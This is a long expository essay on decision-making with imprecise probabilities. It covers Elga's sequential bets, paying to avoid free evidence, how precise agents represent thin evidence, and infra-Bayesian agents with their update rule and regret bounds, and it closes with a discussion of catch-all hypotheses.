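In a problem from Elga, an agent knows that it will be offered two bets on a coin, one right after the other, and that its opinion about the coin will not change between them. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both.

Suppose bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. An agent with a single probability p for heads never refuses both. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and is worth taking if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 and is worth taking if p is above 0.4, so at least one bet is always worth taking. For an agent whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value of each bet is −10. If it applies maximin to each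 bet separately, it refuses both and gives up the certain gain of 5 from taking both. Maximality also permits it to refuse each bet.

Elga considered several ways to repair this. The agent could use the midpoint of its probability range, which makes both bets attractive, but it would then value a ticket paying 100 on heads at exactly 50. Evidence too vague to justify an exact probability also seems too vague to justify an exact price. Alternatively, the agent could narrow its range after refusing bet A, so that it accepts bet B. But under the same rule, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.

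The agent could also plan to accept bet B if it refuses bet A. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting bet B has the same consequences for her whether she refused bet A or was never offered it, so her earlier choice gives her no reason to treat bet B differently. Defenders of plans answer that people who keep to their plans often do better, as Sally would here.

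Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* shows that maximin avoids the problem if the agent looks ahead. An agent that has taken bet A will also take bet B, because taking both guarantees 5, while refusing B risks losing 10. An agent that has refused bet A will refuse bet B and end up with 0. An agent that foresees this takes bet A, because that leads to 5 rather than 0. Chandler proves that such an agent never refuses both bets, whatever its credal set, if it knows its own beliefs, remembers its first choice and is certain that it will choose rationally later.

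Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made the same point, as did Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Bradley (2019) reports that Elga conceded the point in a correction to his paper.

Elga's objection still applies to more permissive rules. Chandler proves that E-admissibility and maximality can allow an agent to refuse both bets even if it looks ahead. Suppose one distribution in its set gives heads probability 1 and another gives tails probability 1. Refusing bet A is better under the first, refusing bet B is better under the second, and the rules don't require the agent to use the same distribution both times. Levi accepted this consequence. He thought requiring agents to keep to one distribution made their judgements too rigid over time.

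Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have proposed rules that connect the two choices. Under Moss's rule, the agent acts on one distribution in its set and rarely switches to another. Bradley shows that all three rules pass Elga's test but cannot justify the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem when the agent makes them one after the other, since no single distribution supports both. The rules avoid the loss by making the agent behave more like one with a single distribution, which removes one of the main reasons for using credal sets.

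### Paying to avoid information

Maximin with foresight passes Elga's test and permits Ellsberg's choices, but it conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a precise agent. Let U(a | e) be the expected utility of action a after observation e. The best the agent can expect without looking is

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a | e),

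whereas if it looks first, it can expect

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a | e).

The second value is at least as high because an agent that has looked can still choose the action it would have chosen without looking. In the mixture case, an agent that gives safety a probability of 0.8 refuses to run the process and gets 0. If it can use the test strip and run the process only after a pass, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.42, so the strip is worth 0.42 to it.

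*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists conditions for the theorem. The agent's choice must not affect how probable the states are, its choices must be consistent over time, and its prior must be proper. Information can also do harm if other people react to the agent having it.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example in which a maximin agent pays to avoid free evidence. Urns X and Y each hold ten marbles. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent does not know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If one urn has fewer black marbles, the other has correspondingly more, so the probability of black is exactly 1/2 and the bet has an expected value of 1.

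Someone now offers to tell the agent which urn the coin selected. Either answer would widen the probability of black to the full range from 0 to 1 (dilation), so the bet's expected value would range from −1 to 3.

| Plan | Lower expectation before the agent looks | Lower expectation after it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Bet without looking | 1 | Not applicable |
| Look, then bet in either case | 1 | −1 |
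| Look, then bet only if the urn is X | −0.5 | −1 for X, 0 for Y |
| Look, then refuse in either case | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is going to look, its best plan is to bet whichever urn it finds. But once it knows the urn and has updated each distribution by Bayes' rule, it prefers to refuse the bet, so it abandons its plan. An agent with foresight expects this, so it values looking at 0 and not looking at 1. It would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid the information, even though the same foresight protects a maximin agent from Elga's bets.

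Information does not always have this effect. If the probability of safety in the mixture case ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, the test strip raises a maximin agent's lower expectation from 0 to 0.18. After a pass, the agent still wants to run the process, as it planned.

Plans can also fail because an agent reconsiders its credal set. In an example from *The Price of Relearning* (2026), the probability of a state ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A signal that is four times as likely in that state as in the alternative moves the range to about 0.63 to 0.90. A gamble that pays 1 in that state and −1 otherwise has a lower expectation of 0.26 on this new range, so the agent plans to take a guaranteed 0.3 instead. If it later forms a different range of 0.7 to 0.9, the gamble's lower expectation is 0.4 and the agent takes the gamble. This is a weaker objection to credal sets, because a precise agent that revises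 its probability without new evidence can also reverse its plans.

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in a 2009 critique of ambiguity aversion that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd. Their central example was rejecting free information, and another was letting sunk costs affect a decision. They also thought that theories of ambiguity aversion lack a useful account of updating.

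Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an agent that refuses information may be weighing the value of that information against the value of commitment. In the urn example, a maximin agent that could commit to betting would have no reason to avoid looking. This explains the refusal, but the agent needs to commit only because it expects to disagree with its own plan later. A precise agent that updates by Bayes' rule does not come to disagree with its plan.

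*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows that, in statistical problems, any later criterion that agrees with a minimax plan leads to the same choices as updating a least favourable prior. Such a prior makes the best achievable result as bad as possible. In the urn example, one least favourable prior makes black equally likely in both urns, and updating it leads the agent to bet after either answer. The agent then behaves like a precise one, but its prior depends on the decision it faces. Infra-Bayesian agents restore consistency by changing the update rule instead.

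### Partial rescues

Bradley and Steele recommend replacing maximin with maximality. An agent that uses maximality may either bet or refuse after it learns which urn the coin selected, so it cannot predict what it will do, and looking has several possible values. Under a member of the set that assigns probability 1 to all the black marbles being in urn X, looking is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the agent's later choices. Paying a small fee not to look and then betting is worth slightly less than 1. Neither option is clearly better, so the agent may choose either.

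Bradley and Steele prove that maximality may permit an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. The later choices that are best according to each probability function in the agent's credal set are always among those the agent may make, and Good's theorem applies to each function separately. Avoiding free evidence therefore never beats obtaining it. They think no plausible rule for credal sets can do better.

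This defence is weak, however. Under this definition, the agent in the urn example may pay almost 1.5 to avoid looking, even though the bet it then takes is worth only 1, which a precise agent would never do.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that information never has a negative value for a maximin agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and is free to ignore what it learns. This agrees with the urn example, where betting whatever the answer is has a lower expectation of 1, the same as betting without looking. The loss comes from choosing again after looking. If the agent has to let its action depend on the signal, information can have a negative value even when the agent chooses in advance. The value is −1/2 in one of Iskandar's examples.

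A maximin agent can also value information too highly. Suppose one action pays 1 in state A and −1 in state B, a second action pays the reverse, and the agent has the vacuous credal set. Its lower expectation is −1 without information and 1 if it learns the state, so it would pay up to 2 to find out. Under any single distribution, the information is worth at most 1. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the actions, its lower expectation without information rises to 0, so it would pay no more than 1.

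Iskandar also gives a practical reason to calculate results across a credal set. In a model of treatments for the side effects of chemotherapy, resolving all the uncertainty would be worth about £329 per patient under a single reference distribution. Across twelve combinations of evidence and their mixtures, the value ranges from £84 to £514, and the preferred treatment also changes. If research is worthwhile only above £250 per patient, it is worthwhile under the reference distribution but not under some of the others. Someone who decides with a single distribution could still use the range to check how much the conclusion depends on which distribution they chose.

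### How a precise agent represents thin evidence

As with the coin of unknown bias, the more evidence behind a precise agent's probability, the less new evidence changes it, a property philosophers call resilience. Suppose two agents in the mixture case both give the next batch a 0.8 probability of being safe, and both refuse to run the process. The first agent's beta distribution is equivalent to having seen four safe batches and one unsafe one, and the second's to having seen 400 safe and 100 unsafe. Two safe tests raise the first agent's probability to 6/7, or 0.857, so it agrees to run the process. The same tests raise the second agent's probability only to 0.801, so it still refuses.

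The difference affects their behaviour even before the tests. The first agent gives two safe tests a probability of 4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3, and running the process would then have an expected utility of 1/7. If it has one batch to run, it would give up as much as 2/3 × 1/7, or about 0.095, in expected utility to have the tests done. The second agent would give up nothing. A precise agent can thus respond to limited evidence by looking for more, without being averse to ambiguity.

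Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that a probability distribution over chances contains more information than a range. For a coin of unknown bias, a range from 0 to 1 shows only which chances the agent considers possible, while a distribution also shows how plausible the agent finds each one.

Joyce objects that an even distribution over a coin's chance of heads commits the agent to very specific opinions. It gives fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses a probability of 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that anyone has enough evidence to call it a mistake to bet on the die instead. Carr replies that the agent can be unsure whether its own probability is the rational one, and so unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake. The choice matters little in any case, since with a $100 prize the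 two bets differ in expected value by only 17 cents.

Carr also considers weighting the members of a credal set by how compatible they are with the evidence, which would avoid giving the set arbitrary edges. But Carr argues that these weights represent opinions an agent already has about which probabilities its evidence supports. Averaging the members using the weights gives a single distribution, so the weighted set amounts to a complicated description of a precise agent.

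An agent's belief need not be indeterminate just because the evidence does not determine a probability. Carr compares this to promising someone £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers. If the trousers are a borderline case, it may be indeterminate whether the money is owed, but this does not create a duty to pay in some indeterminate way. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which precise probability is rational. This is a good reply to the claim that thin evidence requires a credal set, but it leaves open whether an agent may have one and does not help the agent choose a number.

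### Where caution belongs

*Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule* (Soares, 2014) argues that maximizing minimum expected utility (MMEU) is no more careful than maximizing expected utility, although some people favour it because it seems so. In one example, an agent faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000, but its rare prize is large enough to raise its expected value above $2. An MMEU agent assumes that it has the worse box and opens drawer A. The rule protects the agent from its uncertainty about which box it has, but not from the known risk of a large loss.

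Soares thinks caution should come from the utilities instead. Someone who would find losing $898 very painful can reasonably refuse a bet that risks that loss for a slightly higher expected gain. If the payoffs are already utilities, they include the pain, so there is no further reason for caution. This also limits what the example of the drawers shows. The gamble in drawer A looks reckless partly because its payoffs are in dollars. If they were utilities, a precise agent that knew it had the worse box would take the same gamble.

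A stronger objection concerns Gärdenfors and Sahlin's third tennis match, in which one player is far better but the agent doesn't know which. If the agent's probability that a given player wins ranges from 0 to 1, it will refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in its favour. It could avoid this by letting a fair coin choose the player, which gives it a known 1/2 chance of winning. But if it could still withdraw after the coin landed, it would, just as it abandons its plan in the urn example.

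Like Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Soares agrees that people have reason to be suspicious of a stranger who offers a bet. A precise agent can account for this by treating the offer as evidence. But many decisions involve no such opponent, and refusing to act is also a choice with consequences. Soares therefore regards the remaining aversion to ambiguity as a bias.

Adjusting the utilities cannot justify the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. Every bet pays either 1 or nothing, and no probabilities fit both of the usual preferences, however much the agent prefers 1 to nothing. Soares has to treat those preferences as mistakes, while anyone who considers them reasonable has to accept a rule that can make an agent reverse its plans or pay to avoid information.

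## Infra-Bayesian agents

When the maximin agent in the urn example learns which urn the coin selected, it abandons its plan because it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in its credal set and keeps only the updated distributions. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps maximin but changes the update rule. Kosoy and Appel started from a different problem, which is that an agent smaller than its world cannot include a full description of that world among its hypotheses and so cannot rely on guarantees that assume realizability.

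### An agent smaller than its world

Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem is a typical guarantee of this kind. If an agent's prior gives the true environment any positive probability, and the agent keeps to the same policy, its predictions eventually match the true probabilities of what it observes. The theorem gives no guarantee when the prior gives the true environment a probability of 0.

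In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why an agent should expect to be in the second position. The agent has to calculate with all of its hypotheses, so each must require less computation than the agent itself. The agent is therefore too big to fit into its own hypothesis space, and a world that contains the agent is bigger still. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, adds that two agents cannot both model each other perfectly. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, a perfect model of Omega would give Bob a perfect model of himself.

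A reader of Gelb's article objected that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without being able to calculate what it predicts. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair of points is connected or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can tell them apart by asking about a network of n points that are all connected to each other. The first function returns n and the second returns 1. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and that it seems extremely implausible that anyone could specify a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement rather than a proof, but the example does little to weaken it, since an agent that had identified the function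 still could not use it to predict the answers for other large networks.

A false assumption of realizability sometimes does little harm. An agent that gives every bias of a coin equal probability predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses (Laplace's rule of succession). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent's probability of heads approaches 1/2, which misses the pattern but describes the sequence as well as any constant bias could.

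Gelb contrasts this with a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven tosses the agent has seen five heads, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it then favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of the next run. Guessing that each toss will repeat the last one would be wrong only once per run.

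An agent with more hypotheses could learn this sequence, and Solomonoff's prior includes a short program for it. The example shows how badly an agent can do when the truth is missing from its prior. Whether an agent with a very rich prior would have the same problem depends on how much of its world it cannot compute.

### A predictor that chooses the question

Gelb uses a betting game to show how a more powerful opponent, Omega, can exploit a Bayesian. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Omega chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the answers and the bets.

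Bob, a Bayesian, gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so a bet seems to be worth 1.1 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/2 = 0.05, and he accepts. But his planned bets are right on both questions with a probability of only 1/4. In every other case Omega can ask a question that he will get wrong. His true expected payoff per round is

1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

Changing his probabilities would not prevent Bob's losses. Whatever single probability he gives to "yes" on the question he hears, either "yes" or "no" has a probability of at least 1/2, so at least one bet seems to be worth 0.05 or more. He would decline both bets only if he thought that betting on an answer made that answer less likely. A Bayesian could adopt this hypothesis and would soon find that it predicted his losses well, but it is wrong about how the answers arise.

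Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that fixes the probabilities of the answers but does not constrain Omega's choice of question. For any pair of bets she might plan, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question she would get wrong whenever one exists. The lower expectation is therefore −0.475 for betting and 0 for declining, so she declines.

This result depends on Ingrid choosing her bets without randomness. If she could toss a fair coin that Omega could neither predict nor influence, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and betting would be worth 0.05 under every distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or readable by another agent.

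### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can fix some features of the world and leave the rest open, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. Suppose every second coin toss lands heads, and a process too complex for the agent to compute determines the others. The hypothesis "every second toss lands heads" is the credal set of all distributions with that feature. Once an agent has learned this hypothesis, it can bet on those tosses without having any opinion about the others.

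In general, a hypothesis assigns a credal set of possible outcomes to each policy the agent could follow. The agent also has an ordinary prior over hypotheses. It evaluates a policy π in two steps: it finds the policy's lower expectation under each hypothesis, and then it averages these values using the prior. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives the credal set Hᵢ(π), the value of the policy is

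V(π) = Σ wᵢ × min E_μ[U],

where U is utility and the minimum covers all the distributions μ in Hᵢ(π).

For example, an agent in the mixture case might give a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that this is a normal batch, which is safe with probability 0.95, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that someone has tampered with the valves, in which case the ratio could be anything. Running the process is worth 6 × 0.95 − 5 = 0.7 under the first hypothesis and −5 under the second. Its value is therefore

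0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.13,

and the agent runs it. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15 the value would be about −0.16, and it would refuse.

For a single decision, the agent acts just like a maximin agent whose probability of safety ranges from 0.855 to 0.955. The two levels matter when the agent learns, because evidence can shift weight between hypotheses even if some of them never become more precise.

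An agent can build such hypotheses by simplifying a model that is too detailed to use. Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* shows how to do this for a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent merges many detailed states into a few coarse ones. The chance of moving from one coarse state to another may depend on details that the agent ignores, so it uses a credal set for each transition instead of a single distribution. Any guarantee it can make in the coarse model then also holds in the detailed one.

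### An update that remembers the plan

Updating a credal set loses two kinds of information. If distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01, an agent that applies Bayes' rule to each and then treats them equally ignores that A gave the observation 50 times the probability that B did. The agent also loses what each distribution implied about observations that did not occur, which may have mattered to its original plan.

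Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with an affine measure, which consists of a scale λ, a probability distribution μ and an offset b. It gives a course of action the value

λ × E_μ[U] + b.

At the start λ is 1 and b is 0, so the value is an ordinary expected utility. When the agent makes an observation, it does the following for each affine measure, in this order:

- It takes the expected utility that μ assigned to the other branches, weighted by their probabilities, given what the agent would have done there. It multiplies this by λ and adds the result to b.
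- It multiplies λ by the probability that μ gave to the observation.
- It updates μ by Bayes' rule.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest minimum value across the set. The theory also rescales the results to a common unit without changing which action is best.

Without the offset, scaling would give the most influence to the distribution that the evidence counts against, here B. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and the agent expects 0.8 under both distributions whatever it observes. After the observation, scaling alone gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for B, so the minimum is the value under B. The offsets, 0.4 for A and 0.792 for B, bring both totals back to 0.8. The agent's next action can change the total under B by at most 0.01, so B has little influence on the choice.

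Bradley and Steele's urn example shows how the offset preserves a plan. The bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, and the agent planned to take it whichever urn the coin selected. Suppose the agent learns that the coin selected urn X. The table shows the two extreme distributions in the agent's set.

| | All black marbles in X | All black marbles in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1/2 | 1/2 |
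| Expected payoff of betting now | 3 | −1 |
| Offset, from betting if the urn had been Y | 1/2 × (−1) = −0.5 | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Total value of betting | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 |
| Total value of refusing | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |

With the offset, the minimum is 1 for betting and −0.5 for refusing, so the agent bets, as it planned. Without the offset, the minimum would be −0.5 for betting and 0 for refusing, so the agent would refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent also has no reason to pay to avoid learning which urn the coin selected, because it expects to carry out its plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which implements the theory for finite problems, identifies the offset as the difference between the theory and a direct use of credal sets.

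One objection is that the agent counts money it can no longer win. If all the black marbles are in Y, it is about to lose 1, and the 3 it would have won had the coin landed the other way does not reduce that loss. Defenders answer that Bayesians update by Bayes' rule for a similar reason, since the rule leads to the choices their earlier selves would have wanted. But a Bayesian can usually make those choices by considering only the branch it is in, while an infra-Bayesian has to remember the others. An infra-Bayesian also cannot update without a utility function and a plan for what it would have done in the other branches, so its beliefs are no longer separate from its goals.

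The new rule does not eliminate belief inertia. In the mixture case with ten test strips, one plan is to run the process only if all ten pass. For an agent whose only hypothesis is the vacuous credal set, this plan has a lower expectation of about −0.00003, because an unsafe mixture could pass every test. Never running the process has a lower expectation of 0, so the agent never runs it. If the agent instead gives a weight of 1/2 to the vacuous hypothesis and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the mixture is safe with probability 1/2, the plan's value is about 0.087, and the agent runs the process after ten passes. This agent can learn from the tests because its second hypothesis assigns a definite probability to the mixture being safe.

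### Guarantees for learning

Such a theory needs a standard for successful learning that an agent can meet even if it never finds a complete description of its environment. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) developed one for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and observes an outcome. In the classical version, each arm has a fixed but unknown reward distribution. Kosoy replaces this distribution with a fixed but unknown credal set. The outcome can come from a different member of the set in each round, and that member may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's latest choice.

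Regret is normally the difference between what an agent earned and what the best policy would have earned. Kosoy instead compares the agent's earnings with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets. Over N rounds the regret is

N × (highest lower expectation of any arm) − (expected total reward in the worst case).

For a certain class of problems, Kosoy gave an algorithm whose total regret over N rounds grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore approaches 0, and the bound on it falls to roughly a tenth when the number of rounds increases 100-fold.

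A simplified traffic problem shows what the result covers. Each day, a program sets the durations of the lights at two intersections to minimize waiting times. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and the total number of trips has a constant but unknown average. The split between the two can change daily with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Classical bandit theory does not apply because the split follows no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit theory allows rewards to change arbitrarily over time, but it does not apply either because it requires them to vary regularly with the settings, and drivers may suddenly change their route when a red light becomes slightly longer. Kosoy's bound applies because it requires only the constraint on the total to be regular.

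The algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the data so far, picks the one that guarantees the highest reward, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the observations rule out some of the hypotheses on the list. The agent is pessimistic within a hypothesis, where it assumes the worst, but it keeps exploring because it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true.

The bound holds when each credal set is defined only by linear equations on the average outcome. A finite list of numbers must identify the hypothesis and enter those equations linearly. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome, and it must not change too fast as the outcome varies.

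Requiring hypotheses to be equations is restrictive, because many natural hypotheses are inequalities, such as "this process is safe at least 90% of the time". Kosoy proved that dropping this requirement can make learning very slow. In a family of problems that approach pure inequalities, the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. For D = 21 this is N^0.9, so the average regret falls very slowly. However, regret grows only logarithmically if any two hypotheses that disagree about the best arm make predictions at least a fixed distance apart.

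In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let each hypothesis assign any closed, convex set of distributions to an action, including sets defined by inequalities. They call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. Learnability depends mainly on how much reward an agent may have to give up while it still cannot tell the remaining hypotheses apart. If this loss falls fast enough as the agent distinguishes hypotheses more finely, and the agent can estimate the environment well enough, the class is learnable. If the loss falls more slowly than every power of the remaining error, no algorithm can learn the class.

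An algorithm for infra-Bayesian agents estimates the environment using an imaginary prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. It sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor with a true hypothesis profits whenever the odds are far from what the hypothesis allows. The total wealth limits these profits, so the odds cannot be far off for long. Another bettor profits when the odds imply too high a reward, which prevents overoptimistic estimates.

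Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for learning over repeated episodes with a finite number of states and actions. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and theirs grows as √T. For a million episodes, ignoring the other factors, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

These guarantees are limited because they compare the agent only with the expected reward its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose a process is safe 99% of the time and yields an average of 0.94 per round, but the agent's only true hypothesis about it is "safe at least 90% of the time", which guarantees 0.4. If another process reliably yields 0.5, the agent can choose that one forever and have no regret. If the agent also considers the true hypothesis "safe at least 98% of the time", the guaranteed reward rises to 0.88, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis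 must do about as well as its most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. They chose this standard because regret relative to the best action in hindsight, the usual standard, grows exponentially with the length of an episode in some problems of this kind.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore still requires a weaker form of realizability. At least one hypothesis must be true, meaning that its credal sets always include what the environment actually does. The vacuous hypothesis always meets this condition but guarantees only the worst payoff, so the agent needs a true hypothesis that is also informative to guarantee more.

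Limited computing power was one reason for seeking a new theory, but these results do not yet address it. Kosoy left the question of how much computation the bandit algorithm needs for later work, and Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Both frameworks also restart the agent's situation in each round or episode, so they do not cover an agent that can ruin a plant permanently, as in Leike and Hutter's traps.

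*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simpler problem that has sets but no probabilities. The agent sees a situation and predicts a set of labels. For example, the laws of physics limit where a car can be one second from now, but the driver's decisions determine which of those positions it reaches. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and excludes every label that the true hypothesis rules out. The second condition prevents the agent from succeeding by always predicting every label.

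In classical online learning, the unavoidable number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. Kosoy proved that ambiguous predictions add exactly one further possibility: growth of about √N. This happens, for example, if both 0 and 1 are possible in every situation except one, where only 1 is possible, and the agent does not know which one. If the agent has seen only 1s in some situation, it may be making a mistake each time it lists 0 as possible, and no observation will reveal this, but if it stops listing 0, a 0 may occur. The results assume that the number of labels is finite and that the class contains a true hypothesis. Kosoy's early attempts to remove the second assumption suggested that the classical methods do not work here.

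### The meteor and the farewell

One might expect an agent that always considers the worst case to think only of disasters. In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a critic imagined an agent playing slot machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment. The critic wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor and concentrate on the machines.

The usual reply is that the prior over hypotheses solves this problem. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does. If death has a utility of −100, this hypothesis adds 0.05 × (−100) = −5 to the value of every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. The same is true of any hypothesis under which all policies have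 the same worst-case utility, whether that utility is low or high.

Another participant pointed out that some actions would still matter a little if a meteor were coming, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Suppose playing is worth 1 more than saying goodbye if all is normal, and saying goodbye is worth 1 more if the meteor strikes. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor compares −100 with −99 and spends its time on farewells. With the 95% and 5% weights, playing has an advantage of 0.95 × 1 against 0.05 × 1, so the agent plays. In general, if the meteor hypothesis has weight w, normal life favours playing by g, and the meteor favours saying goodbye by m, the agent plays as long as

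(1 − w) × g > w × m.

This answers the objection only when w × m is small. If saying goodbye were worth 20 more in the event of a meteor, the agent would compare 0.95 with 1 and stop playing. A Bayesian would also multiply the stakes by the probability of a meteor. If it gave a meteor a 1% chance even under the "anything could happen" hypothesis, it would compare about 1 with 0.01 and keep playing. The infra-Bayesian agent acts as if that chance were 100%, so a small weight on a very open hypothesis can have a large effect on its behaviour.

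The same calculation applies to more destructive precautions. A third participant worried that an agent might waste energy to keep it from a hidden enemy. Burning fuel improves the worst case under any hypothesis in which the worst possible harm grows with the energy available. An agent that considers such a hypothesis will burn fuel if the hypothesis has enough weight and the benefit is large enough. Learning can reduce this weight, but only if the agent also has a more definite hypothesis that predicts the evidence better.

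### What the designer still has to choose

The theory does not determine which kinds of ignorance belong in the prior and which belong inside a hypothesis, and the designer's choice can change what the agent does. With weights of 0.85 on a normal batch and 0.15 on tampering, the agent in the mixture case refuses to run the process because tampering could produce any ratio. If the designer instead represents tampering by a uniform distribution over x, the value of running the process under that hypothesis rises from −5 to −1.25. The total value is then about +0.41, so the agent runs it. However, the result then depends again on whether the agent uses x or 1/x.

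The weights on the hypotheses also need a source. One suggestion is to start with a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's and replace each hypothesis with a less detailed one that the agent can compute. The resulting prior still depends on the choice of universal machine, and also on the choice of which details to leave out. The regret bounds don't depend on the weights because they hold for every hypothesis in a class, but someone has to choose the class. It must be small enough to learn and still contain a true hypothesis that implies a worthwhile guarantee.

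Using maximin within each hypothesis is also a choice. Its defenders point out that if the environment satisfies a hypothesis that the agent can learn, the agent eventually earns at least the payoff guaranteed under that hypothesis. An agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee. This is a good reason to use maximin when someone needs a guarantee, but it does not show that the agent should give up a likely gain to get one.

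## Situations the agent's model leaves out

An infra-Bayesian agent does not need a full description of its environment, but the worst case it guards against is only the worst outcome it can represent. In the mixture case, suppose a residue in the tank could react with the first liquid and cause a loss of 100. An agent with no concept of residues would still calculate a lower expectation of −5, even with the vacuous credal set.

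### "Something else"

An agent can suspect that its list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing. The simplest way to represent this suspicion is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and give it some probability.

An agent that reserves some probability for "something else" has difficulty updating it on new evidence. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.85 to a safe mixture, 0.10 to an unsafe ratio and 0.05 to something else. Foam then appears on the surface, which the agent expects in 1% of safe mixtures and 2% of mixtures with an unsafe ratio. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent also needs the probability of foam if something else is going on. If it uses 1%, the probability of something else falls slightly, to 0.045. If it uses 90%, the probability rises to 0.81. A specific hypothesis about residues would imply a figure, but "something else" stands for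 all the hypotheses the agent has not thought of. The figure would be a weighted average of the probability of foam under each of them, and the agent knows neither those probabilities nor the weights.

The agent can still compare the hypotheses it has. After the foam appears, the odds of a safe mixture against an unsafe ratio are 4.25 to 1, whatever likelihood the agent assigns to the catch-all. But the agent cannot tell whether both hypotheses are wrong, and it has no payoff to assign to running the process if they are.

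Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, discuss the same obstacle in estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Assigning probabilities normally requires events that someone can describe and tell apart, and nobody has yet imagined some of the relevant harms. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The United States government already has insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Once a scenario describes an event, ordinary methods apply to it. This is useful, but it does not reveal how much remains unimagined.

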